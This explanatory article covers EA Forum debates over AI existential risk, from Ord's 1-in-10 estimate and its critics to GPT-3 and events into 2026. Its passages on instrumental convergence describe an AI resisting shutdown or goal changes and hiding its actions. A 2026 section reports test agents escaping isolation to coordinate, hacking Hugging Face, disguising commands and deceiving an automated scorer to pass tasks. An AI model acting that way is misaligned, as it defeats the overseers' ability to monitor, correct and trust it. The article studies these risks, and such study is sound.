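# AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020: The Precipice, GPT-3 and the biological anchors forecast

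## The forum in early 2020 and Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the main public discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called "karma". In 2020 the writers included full-time researchers, charity staff, students and people with unrelated jobs. They argued about global poverty and farm animals as well as the distant future. They also argued about how likely artificial intelligence was to ruin humanity's prospects, how soon powerful systems might come, and who should work on the problem.

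An existential catastrophe, as most of these writers used the term, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia that humanity could never recover from. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators or people in general want. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some threshold, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

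Much of the technical argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites with many of the same readers. The Future of Life Institute said in its podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020) that it would post its episodes to LessWrong for discussion and copy those on alignment to the Alignment Forum. Several organisations supplied writers and material to all of these sites. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good and runs a podcast of long interviews. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded a large share of the research on AI risk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's centre for research on the long-term future. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had co-founded effective altruism and was a trustee of 80,000 Hours. His book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, put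 numbers on the risks and drew attention on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### How Ord reached one in ten

The book has a table of Ord's best guesses at the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He went through the table that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

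| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
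| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. The estimates for natural risks are so low because *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be far smaller. Industrial civilisation is only about two centuries old, and the same method applied to its survival gives a figure of 50 per cent a century, which is too high to be reassuring. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord's estimates were higher for newer dangers. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, because precedents mostly provide evidence that the rate is low.

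That leaves open where to start when there is no precedent. One school would begin with a tiny probability and raise it only as hard evidence comes in. Ord rejects this in the book. He begins with an overall impression, adjusts it in the light of the evidence, and concedes that where evidence is thin the starting point matters a good deal. For AI he splits the question in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI more intelligent than humanity this century) × P(humanity loses control of its future, given such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

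Ord's one-in-two chance is roughly what AI experts say, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public give about the same. His book cites a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Taken literally, that forecast implies a chance well above one half over a full century, so Ord's figure was, if anything, cautious.

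Ord gives a verbal argument for the second factor. Reinforcement learning was then a leading approach to AGI. In it, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that earn more. Ord argues that human values are too complex to write down as a reward and that nobody can yet infer them fully from behaviour, so the agent would pursue a flawed copy. If it were capable enough, it would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it would earn no reward while off. It would also have reason to resist changes to its goals, gather resources and hide its actions from people who might interfere. The claim that most goals give a capable agent such reasons is called instrumental convergence. The agent would not need robots, because it could copy itself across insecure computers, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it, all of which human criminals have already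 managed.

Ord bases the 20 per cent figure on the judgement of people working on alignment, rather than deriving it from the points above. They find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so he argues that anyone claiming much better than an 80 per cent chance of success owes an explanation. In the same 2016 survey, half of the researchers gave a probability of at least 5 per cent that the long-term effect of AGI would be "extremely bad", so Ord's conditional figure is about four times that of the median respondent.

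Koehler pressed him on whether people would really build something with a one-in-five chance of ending their control of the future. Ord answered that nuclear powers had built arsenals they knew to be ruinous because they had incentives to do so. Developers will also differ in their estimates of the danger, and those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who think it is small.

Ord says the estimates in the table show an order of magnitude, and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". They also assume that humanity responds to the dangers as they grow. If humanity carried on as usual, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which he expects people to remove in time. In the interview he added that the AI figure is not an estimate of extinction risk, since an AI in control might well keep humans alive for its own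 purposes.

### First reactions

In March, forum users put questions to Ord in an AMA ("ask me anything") thread that was part of an online conference. He was to answer on video. One reader pointed out that many people would not yet have Ord's book, let alone have finished it, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had held his AMA two months after his own book on AI came out. Another commenter replied that Ord would hold a written AMA later in the year. Many of the questions had little to do with the book's numbers and covered infinite ethics, productivity tips and funny things Nick Bostrom had said.

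A few readers did ask about the numbers. One asked whether it worried Ord that so few peer-reviewed publications made the case for AGI risk in terms relevant to current machine learning. The concern was fair, because the second factor rested on expert opinion and a general argument about reward-seeking agents, not on experiments with existing systems. Another asked whether a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) would put the century's risk closer to FHI's view or to the philosopher Will MacAskill's. A superforecaster replied that skill at updating on concrete evidence might not carry over to weighing arguments. They also thought FHI was a strange benchmark, since people who find existential risk urgent are the ones who try to work there.

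The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed The Precipice on his site Slate Star Codex, and the EA Forum carries a copy. He had expected the book to be alarmist, but Ord kept rejecting bad reasons for worry, and most of his estimates struck Alexander as low. Ord's statistical care impressed Alexander so much that he was happy to take the figures at face value. He said little about AI, explaining that his readers already knew the arguments. The statistical care is easiest to see in the pages on asteroids and volcanoes, where Ord could use the rates of past events, and it does not carry over to his AI estimate, which has no such rates behind it.

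James Fodor and Ben Garfinkel argued for figures lower than Ord's on the EA Forum later that spring and summer. A LessWrong reader used to the gloomier outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group in Berkeley, later asked why Ord was so optimistic.

### Michael Aird's analysis and database

The closest early reading came from Michael Aird, a newcomer to the forum who worked for the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, posted on the EA Forum in April, praised the book but asked how anyone could know such quantities to within a factor of 3. There are data and decent models for asteroids, but not for most of the risks in the table, and Aird thought that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of study. For AI, the uncertainty is mostly on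 the low side, because the true risk could be a hundred times lower than 1 in 10 but not a hundred times higher.

A commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested that the factor of 3 came from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between one power of ten and the next is √10, or about 3.16, times the smaller, so calling 1 in 10 the right order of magnitude means that the risk lies between about 3 and 32 per cent. Aird accepted this as roughly correct but was still surprised, because Ord had written about the need to allow for errors in one's models. Ord's own remarks suggest that he did not treat the factor of 3 as a strict limit. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2 per cent was "not all that different" from his, and in the book he says much the same of 1 in 100, though both lie outside a factor of 3. He reasoned that modest evidence could move a person from one figure to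 the other, and that either would make AI a global priority.

Aird's second complaint matters more for anyone who wants to use the estimate. Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. Aird listed five kinds of catastrophe that it might include:

- AI systems that do not even try to follow the instructions or values of their operators, such as an agent that schemes to seize power;
- systems that do try, but make a catastrophic mistake;
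- systems that faithfully serve their operators against everyone else, for instance under a malicious or power-hungry group;
- systems that serve the values people think they have, which turn out not to be the values they would hold on reflection;
- systems that are not agents at all but make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by upsetting the balance of nuclear deterrence.

Ord's chapter concentrates on the scheming agent, which he calls the most plausible case, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future under AI control. So the 1 in 10 might cover all five kinds of risk or only some of them. If it covers only some, the rest might be negligible, or they might add a further risk that appears nowhere in the table. Aird suspected that at least the first four kinds each contribute substantially. If so, and if Ord's figure covers only some of those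 four, the full risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10. In the interview, Ord describes his 20 per cent figure as the chance that humanity does not come through the transition in charge of its own future, which fits a takeover or a slow slide better than it fits a dictator with obedient machines.

Commenters on the post also debated the size of the estimates. One, Tobias, thought them too high, given how hard it is to kill people in remote villages and submarines. He argued that if engineered pandemics and unknown technologies each carried a 3 per cent chance of extinction, the world should already have seen lesser versions that killed a tenth of humanity. Another commenter replied that some dangers have no common lesser version, and that an AI with the means and motive to kill 10 per cent of people would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone. Aird took a position between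 them. He argued that the main dangers come from technologies that do not exist yet, so the absence of small disasters so far proves little, but he had seen no strong argument that AI catastrophes must be all or nothing.

MichaelStJules had also wondered whether anyone else had worked as hard on such probabilities. On 15 April, Aird posted *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) to the EA Forum, with a spreadsheet of every figure he could find. He had noticed that people in the movement kept citing a single source, an informal survey of reportedly 13 researchers at a 2008 conference. He believed the survey had influenced his own choice of career. He now expected people to cite Ord's table instead, for perhaps another dozen years.

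Aird worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, and about information cascades, in which people copy estimates from one another and mistake the agreement for confirmation. Agreement between Ord and the 2008 survey would be weak evidence in any case, since the survey also came out of FHI. Aird also distrusted the estimates because many were quick guesses, it was often unclear what they were estimates of, and the people who made them had chosen the field because they were worried. He still thought numbers were better than words like "plausible". To reduce anchoring, he offered a blank copy of the spreadsheet for readers to fill in before they looked, and then so many conflicting figures that no single one could serve as the anchor. Beard, Rowe and Fox made a related complaint in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood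 of Existential Hazards* (2020) that researchers in the field often cited badly made estimates when sounder ones were available.

### What Ord has said since

Ord returned to his table of risk estimates in February 2024, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in California. *The Precipice Revisited* describes three changes in AI since he wrote the book. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text, had replaced game-playing agents as the leading systems. They are not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his chapter did not directly apply to them, although he expected that people would be able to build agents from them, as developers since have. Their training text also included a great deal about human values, so the problem shifted from teaching a system about ethics to making it care. Ord said this change had mixed effects on the risk. He thought the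 other two changes were a harmful race between the largest technology companies and a welcome new interest from governments. As evidence of the race's harm, he cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. He gave no new figures but said that none of the old ones had changed much, and he saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from AI.

A comment on the EA Forum post *The Precipice Revisited* bears on Aird's fear of anchoring. Vasco Grilo wrote that he used to defer to Ord a lot but had stopped because his own investigations kept producing extinction risks orders of magnitude lower. His estimate for nuclear war was more than 800,000 times lower than Ord's. Other commenters told him he was putting far too much faith in one model to get such a tiny number. The dispute was about war and volcanoes, not AI, but it confirms that at least one careful reader had been relying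 on Ord's table.

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had risen or fallen, and he was not sure. He said it was lucky that the easiest route to capable AI was to imitate people, since nobody had chosen that route for safety reasons. He weighed this against the race to develop AI and evidence that companies would cut corners to win.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), posted to the EA Forum on 18 March, argues that nobody should hold a narrow forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. For AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress, Ord gives a median date of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. The top of that interval implies a chance of about 90 per cent within a century, whereas his 2020 calculation used 50 per cent for a similar event. Ord has not redone the calculation,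 but multiplying the 90 per cent by his 2020 figure of a 20 per cent chance of losing control, given such AI, would give a risk of 18 per cent, which is within a factor of 3 of the original 1 in 10. To keep the answer at 1 in 10, he would have to believe that the chance of losing control has fallen to about 11 per cent.

His view of what can be done has changed more visibly. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that slowing technological progress was extremely difficult in practice and that he did not recommend trying. His book treated it as common ground that immediate regulation of AI research would be a mistake. In Wiblin's July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China were both possible. He also wanted an immediate ban on AI systems whose written reasoning humans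 cannot monitor.

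## Disputes over the size of the risk, spring and summer 2020

James Fodor posted his critical review of *The Precipice* on the EA Forum between March and July 2020. He multiplied four probabilities to estimate the AI risk at 1 in 2,000, whereas Ord had multiplied two to reach 1 in 10.

Fodor thought the exact size of the risk mattered because Ord's main claim is that humanity is passing through a short period of danger too great to sustain for many centuries. A risk that was merely higher than people would like would not support that claim. Fodor added that predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, and that people should divide money and effort among risks in proportion to their size. He thought Ord had greatly overestimated the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics.

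### Fodor's objections and Shah's replies

Fodor doubted that AI researchers know when AGI will come, because they study particular techniques rather than long-run trends in technology, and their predecessors had wildly overestimated symbolic AI in the 1950s and 1960s and expert systems in the 1980s. He also cited a footnote in Ord's book about the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave a date of 2061 when asked about machines outdoing people at every task, but 2138 when asked about every occupation. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he would still ask AI experts first, because specialists in extrapolation would not know which trends to extrapolate. He found it "ridiculous" to conclude from ignorance about timelines that the risk is low. The objection does not change Fodor's total, because he put the chance of AGI within a century at one half, as Ord did.

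Fodor also thought deep learning had theoretical limits that would take new ideas to overcome. Small changes to an image could fool a network, systems needed huge datasets, and what they learned on one task did not carry over to others. Ord had called programs that learned Atari games from the screen a proof of concept for general agents. Fodor called this a gross overstatement, since an Atari game has few possible actions, no hidden information and a clear score. Shah answered that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar already played far more complicated video games with many possible actions and hidden information, though still with a clear score. He said he would bet on AI working well without a clear measure of success within five years. In March 2023 he added a note that ChatGPT and similar systems had borne this out after about two and a half years. Deep learning has since also produced general-purpose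 agents, which Fodor's list of limits gave little reason to expect.

His third objection was that intelligence is not the same as power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who came to hold a large share of the world's power. Fodor replied that they were not the greatest minds of their time and rose by winning followers and capturing existing institutions. He thought an AI without a body would struggle to inspire that kind of loyalty or fear. Shah pointed out that during the pandemic everyone was dealing with other people through a laptop screen. He also argued that if some quality other than intelligence lets an agent dominate the world, future AI might be superhuman at that too.

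Ord's argument about motive assumes an agent that maximises reward. Fodor observed that people often settle for what is good enough, follow habits or avoid risks, and he saw no reason why an AI must be different. He also thought scientists would probably simulate a whole human brain before they built AGI by other means, and could then raise the simulated mind much as parents raise a child. Shah accepted the criticism of Ord's reward argument.

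Finally, Fodor thought that AI rule would not necessarily last. He argued that people are not bound to the goals evolution gave them, so an AI in charge might change its goals over time too. Shah put the chance of this saving humanity below 1 per cent, because he saw no reason to expect a system misaligned enough to subjugate humanity to change in humanity's favour.

### Where the numbers part

Fodor gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Shah gave his own probabilities for the same steps, and then for a version in which many AI systems take over together.

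| Step | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within a century | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI is able to take over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 for ability and motive together |
| AI has a reason to take over | 0.1 | 0.3 | (included above) |
| Humanity dies out or never regains control | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Product** | **0.0005** | **about 0.012** | **about 0.08** |

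Fodor's result is 200 times lower than Ord's. They agree on the first step, so the whole gap comes from their estimates of what happens after AGI arrives. Ord uses a single factor of 0.2 for this, while Fodor uses three factors that multiply to 0.001.

Shah's figure for one dominant AI is about 24 times Fodor's. Permanence accounts for a factor of 9.9, motive for 3 and the arrival of AGI for 1.6, while Shah's lower figure for ability halves the total. If Fodor had accepted Shah's number for permanence and kept the rest, his estimate would have risen from 0.05 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. His 0.1 for permanence is hard to defend. It has to cover extinction as well as lasting rule, and Fodor conceded that an AI changing its mind later is irrelevant if everyone is dead. A system that had seized power would also have good reason to stop anyone from taking it back.

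Shah chose 0.05 for ability because he expected many AI systems of similar strength, not one that could overpower the rest. If one did overpower the rest, he thought, it had probably taken people by surprise, and they were then less likely to have solved alignment, so he raised the figure for motive to 0.3. He preferred the version with many systems. There he gave a 10 per cent chance that a large share of them would want power and about a 95 per cent chance that they could then take it, which he rounded to 0.1 for the two together. His total of 8 per cent is close to Ord's and nearly seven times his first answer, although he had changed only his picture of how a takeover would happen.

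This is a general weakness of the method, because a chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to disaster, while the full risk includes every route. Fodor's chain for engineered pandemics had five steps and came to 2 in a million, more than 10,000 times below Ord's 1 in 30. Aird, who added both figures to his database, liked the explicit estimates but warned that the approach can miss disasters with several possible causes or with causes that nobody foresees. Fodor told readers not to take his numbers very seriously, but defended his method as more transparent than Ord's. He had a point, since Shah could show exactly where he disagreed with Fodor. Aird thought the exchange useful enough to add to his LessWrong reading list, *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* (2020).

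### Perfect optimisers and real training

Shah replaced Ord's argument about motive with one from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell describes AI researchers as trying to build machines that optimise a fixed objective. Because of instrumental convergence, a machine that did this extremely well would be dangerous under most objectives people could write down. The field would therefore cause a catastrophe if it achieved its stated goal, so someone has to change that goal first.

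Another commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, agreed with most of Shah's reply but not with this. He doubted that a whole field has a stated goal. In modern machine learning, engineers give the objective to the training algorithm, and the resulting system's goals depend on its design and training in complicated ways. He compared Shah's argument to warning against bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole, which may be true but has little to do with why bombs are dangerous. He also gave the example of a program that learns to label small pictures. However good the training algorithm, the program would memorise the pictures long before it learned anything about taking over the world. To be dangerous, a system would also need a great deal of information about the world, and perhaps long interaction with it.

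Ngo's main fear was inner misalignment, in which training gives a system goals other than the ones its objective was meant to reward. Shah's argument concerned outer misalignment, in which the objective itself is wrong. Shah worried about both, but somewhat more about inner misalignment, because he expected researchers to fix outer misalignment in the normal course of their work. He did not think his argument required a system to pursue goals perfectly, only much better than humans do.

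They also disagreed about what the argument was for. Ngo compared it to the statement that everyone will die if humanity forgets to eat in 2021, which is true but gives nobody a reason to worry. Shah replied that nobody has to do research to make people eat, whereas nobody yet knew how to fix the problem he had described. That is a fair case for doing the research, but it does not help with the table, because a claim about what would happen if nothing changed does not show whether the chance of a dangerous motive is 3 per cent or 30. Ngo had looked for a better argument to recommend and found no satisfactory public case that AGI would be dangerous, which he called "a clear failure of the field".

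### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic argument

In July, Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, took questions on the EA Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, about a long 80,000 Hours interview recorded about a year earlier. He no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) very compelling. In the classic picture of the risk, AI goes quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Its makers must work out which goals to give it before then, and most mistakes would leave it with reasons to seize control.

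Garfinkel expected progress to be more or less continuous. He thought countless training runs over several years, rather than one decisive run, would produce systems of middling ability for many different jobs. People would learn from small failures by trial and error.

He also argued that a system's goals and capabilities develop together. If a cleaning robot's only goal were to minimise dust, for example, its makers would see the mistake during training, probably before the robot had learned to use a door knob and certainly before it knew how to take over the world. Developers would also have a commercial reason to find ways for systems to learn what people want, because nobody can write down an adequate reward by hand for most useful jobs. He thought an accidental catastrophe would therefore require both that promising alignment methods still produce murderous systems and that nobody notices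 serious faults until it is too late, and he doubted both. If the methods tended to make systems deceptive, he expected people to see failed or harmless attempts at deception first.

He still accepted the older premises of instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. But he thought they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high risk.

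Several commenters disputed the claim that seeing faults early would lead to safe AI. Elliot argued that an AI might look perfectly aligned while it was weaker than people and show its real aims only once it was strong, and that no training environment could reproduce being the most powerful agent on Earth. Garfinkel replied that a sudden leap in capability would make this problem worse, but that gradual progress would give people many chances to find the fault. Elliot also asked about a world with several misaligned AGIs. Garfinkel agreed that this would be an existential risk, and said humanity should not rely on the AGIs to keep each other in check, just as gorillas should not rely on wars between humans to protect them.

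Another commenter, Ofer, asked Garfinkel to imagine a much more powerful version of the program that selects posts for Facebook users. That program might learn to make people depressed because depressed people scroll more, and to behave well whenever engineers were likely to notice. Garfinkel thought it would be too short-sighted to form grand schemes, since its reward would probably depend on a single browsing session. Ofer replied that Facebook wants its users to still be there next month, so it has reason to train for longer horizons. Someone else observed that recommendation and trading systems often make money for a company at the expense of other people. The company then has little reason to fix the fault, even after noticing it. This is a serious gap in Garfinkel's argument, which relies on the people who train a system wanting to correct it.

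Another objection was that if goals and capabilities are inseparable, as Garfinkel's second point held, developers might know exactly which goals they want and still be unable to build a capable system that has them. Garfinkel accepted the logic but was not very worried. He expected methods of learning human preferences to improve before anyone could build such dangerous systems, and he thought that no sane developer would knowingly deploy a system likely to kill them.

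Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent, 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's estimate. He considered this low for the field, though not uniquely so, and more than high enough to justify a lot of work. Aird replied that, of the estimates in his own database, only Fodor's was lower. A commenter recalled Garfinkel saying in the interview that his estimate had fallen about tenfold, which would put his earlier estimate at 1 to 10 per cent, with Ord's at the top of that range.

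### Had the community deferred too much?

A commenter asked whether effective altruists had examined the arguments for AI risk properly or had just deferred to one another. Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but was not sure what. He recalled that a few years earlier, people concerned with the long-term future had thought the risk very high, expected AGI soon and suddenly, and regarded every criticism as weak. He was fairly confident that average views had since become less gloomy. He said new evidence could not fully explain the change, because people could have made many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and had made some of them. He thought people had deferred too much and had also underestimated how uncertain and optimistic the leading figures were.

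Max Daniel, another commenter, remembered it differently. He wrote that the main positions of 2020 were already visible in 2016, and that by the summer of 2017 people at key organisations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom model. Few of the people he knew had changed their minds. He thought the average view had shifted because newcomers, many of them trained in machine learning, held different views. Shah sided with Garfinkel. He also corrected Daniel's account of the newcomers, saying that he and others had moved into machine learning because they thought it was a better route to safety, and Daniel conceded the point.

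Daniel did agree with Garfinkel about deference. He recalled people in 2016 and 2017 poring over cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand, and a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" when nobody around him knew which people or how short. No survey backs these recollections, and they do not entirely conflict, since an average can move when new people arrive even if nobody changes their mind. One commenter suggested looking instead at how much money and how many careers had gone to AI. Garfinkel thought those decisions might still have been about right, because so few people had worked on AI safety in 2017, but said it would be unnerving if people had made them for bad reasons.

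### Deception before catastrophe

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident is a good test of Garfinkel's prediction that people would see harmless deception first. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

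OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks. In each, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

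Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they set out to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while really running another. Every case the investigators saw was small.

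This is close to what Garfinkel predicted, since people caught the deception long before any catastrophe. It fits less well with his doubt that promising methods would produce dangerous systems, because a leading developer's agents had lied, hacked and conspired over a test score. Their conduct was still far less serious than mass murder. Fodor's view of power looks weaker too. He had suggested that intelligence alone might not supply large-scale cooperation, yet these agents divided up the work and assigned one another jobs, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Shah's second scenario depends on that kind of coordination.

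Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), on the EA Forum, that they discovered the tampering with transcripts only on their second-to-last day. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Six months earlier, the typical known case had been a single agent altering a test or opening an answer file. Cotra felt the new incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She was not sure there would be another warning as clear, because the July agents had concentrated on fooling an automated scorer and later ones might concentrate on fooling people.

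Forum readers questioned the step to a takeover. One thought most ways an AI might seize power would not be available within six months, and another replied that Cotra's forecast for that period covered only the hidden operation. A third suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that secrecy had turned out to be useful. That may well be right, but it would still be an example of instrumental convergence.

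An early warning makes a catastrophe less likely only if developers respond with a fix that still works on more capable systems. If they merely train agents to avoid the behaviour that investigators caught, later transcripts may look cleaner while the underlying problem remains. Nobody can tell from the deceptions already found how many were missed. Garfinkel's argument depends on people both noticing faults and fixing them, and so far there is much better evidence that they notice faults than that they fix them.

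### The optimizer's curse

A more recent argument for low estimates does not depend on how AI works. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, posted on the EA Forum on 11 June, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) applied the "optimizer's curse" to rankings such as Ord's. When someone makes rough guesses about many dangers, the largest guess tends to be too high. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and guesses about them are typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The highest of the ten guesses will usually be about 30 times too high, so one danger will seem to carry a risk of about 1 in 300.

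titotal simulated the process with a few large risks, many small ones and very noisy guesses. The median overestimate for the top-ranked threat was more than 50,000 times. Taken literally, that would cut Ord's figure for AI to less than 1 in 500,000, which is 250 times lower even than Fodor's. titotal did not claim such precision, and warned that the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower, though it remained very large under most of the assumptions tried.

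The size of the curse depends mainly on how noisy the guesses are. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But disagreement across a group, including people who may have barely thought about the question, is a poor measure of the error in one careful estimate. The curse is also smaller if a forecaster has already adjusted uncertain guesses towards a sensible starting point. Ord did adjust his first impressions, though nobody can check whether he adjusted them enough. The simulation contains no information about AI, so it can justify a low starting point but cannot show how far evidence such as the Hugging Face attack should raise the estimate from there.

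When a commenter questioned the assumptions, titotal ran the model again with milder ones. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Dividing Ord's 1 in 10 by 100 gives 1 in 1,000, the bottom of Garfinkel's range.

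## GPT-3 and the debate over AI safety careers

OpenAI published GPT-3 in late May 2020, while readers of the EA Forum were still arguing over Ord's numbers. GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters, the values set during training. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in a vast collection of internet text. Earlier language models usually needed extra training, called fine-tuning, for each new task. Tom Brown and his co-authors at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. It could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogy questions from a college entrance test. *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports that it could also write fiction, press releases, working code and news articles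 that people had trouble telling from human ones.

### Why size mattered

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explained why this was surprising. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, but had much the same design, which was already out of date. Besides common language tasks such as summarising, which GPT-2 could manage, GPT-3 could follow directions and learn new tasks on the spot, although nobody had built that ability into it. This was evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks keep gaining abilities as they get more compute and data, without cleverer designs.

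Researchers at OpenAI had already found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Gwern had suspected from other large models that the gains were starting to tail off, but GPT-3's error still fell in line with the power law.

Gwern conjectured that the new abilities arose because networks learn the simplest way to predict their training text. A small network trained on a little text does best by memorising, so it might store a table of the sums it has seen. The internet contains far too many sums to store this way, so as the training data grows, a procedure for doing arithmetic eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the answers. Gwern thought that the ability to learn from examples arose in the same way, because the training text contains countless small tasks that differ slightly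 from one another. The curves measure errors in predicting words, and nobody could tell from them which ability would appear at what size.

Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters were possible for $10 million to $100 million. Gwern also dismissed AI researchers' forecasts, arguing that the researchers had no coherent account of how progress happens and had not seen GPT-3 coming. This challenged Ord, who drew on the views of such experts when he put the chance of AGI within a century at one in two. If Gwern was right, surveys of these experts were unreliable and could err in either direction, though GPT-3 suggested that they underestimated the pace of progress. Gwern was wrong, however, to think it unlikely that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. By 2024 Ord was describing such a race.

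### Reactions on and off the forum

Some readers of LessWrong changed their forecasts immediately. One commenter on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a post of stories written by the model, had put a 50 per cent chance on human-level AGI within 40 years and shortened that to 10.

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted on the Alignment Forum, Jones worried that the world had been able to build transformative AI for some time without anyone noticing. Such an overhang would mean sudden progress once somebody noticed. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. It took longer than that. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

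The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) made a smaller change to his timelines in his August blog post *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at at least 95 per cent of economically valuable work.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Irpan's forecast in 2015 | Irpan's forecast in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
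| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

He warned that he had no argument for these particular years. The early date changed the most, so he had become more open to AGI arriving soon but no more confident that it would arrive by 2070.

The EA Forum seems to have had less of this discussion that summer, and much of it came up in threads about other topics. In the July thread where Garfinkel took questions, Max Daniel mentioned meeting people who made fairly specific claims that GPT-3 was evidence that transformative AI would arrive soon. Another commenter thought the model counted against Garfinkel's view that an AI system's goals and abilities develop together, because OpenAI had built something capable first and people were now working out how to direct it to useful ends. Someone replied that GPT-3 could talk about human values as well as it talked about anything else, so a more capable version might help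 with alignment.

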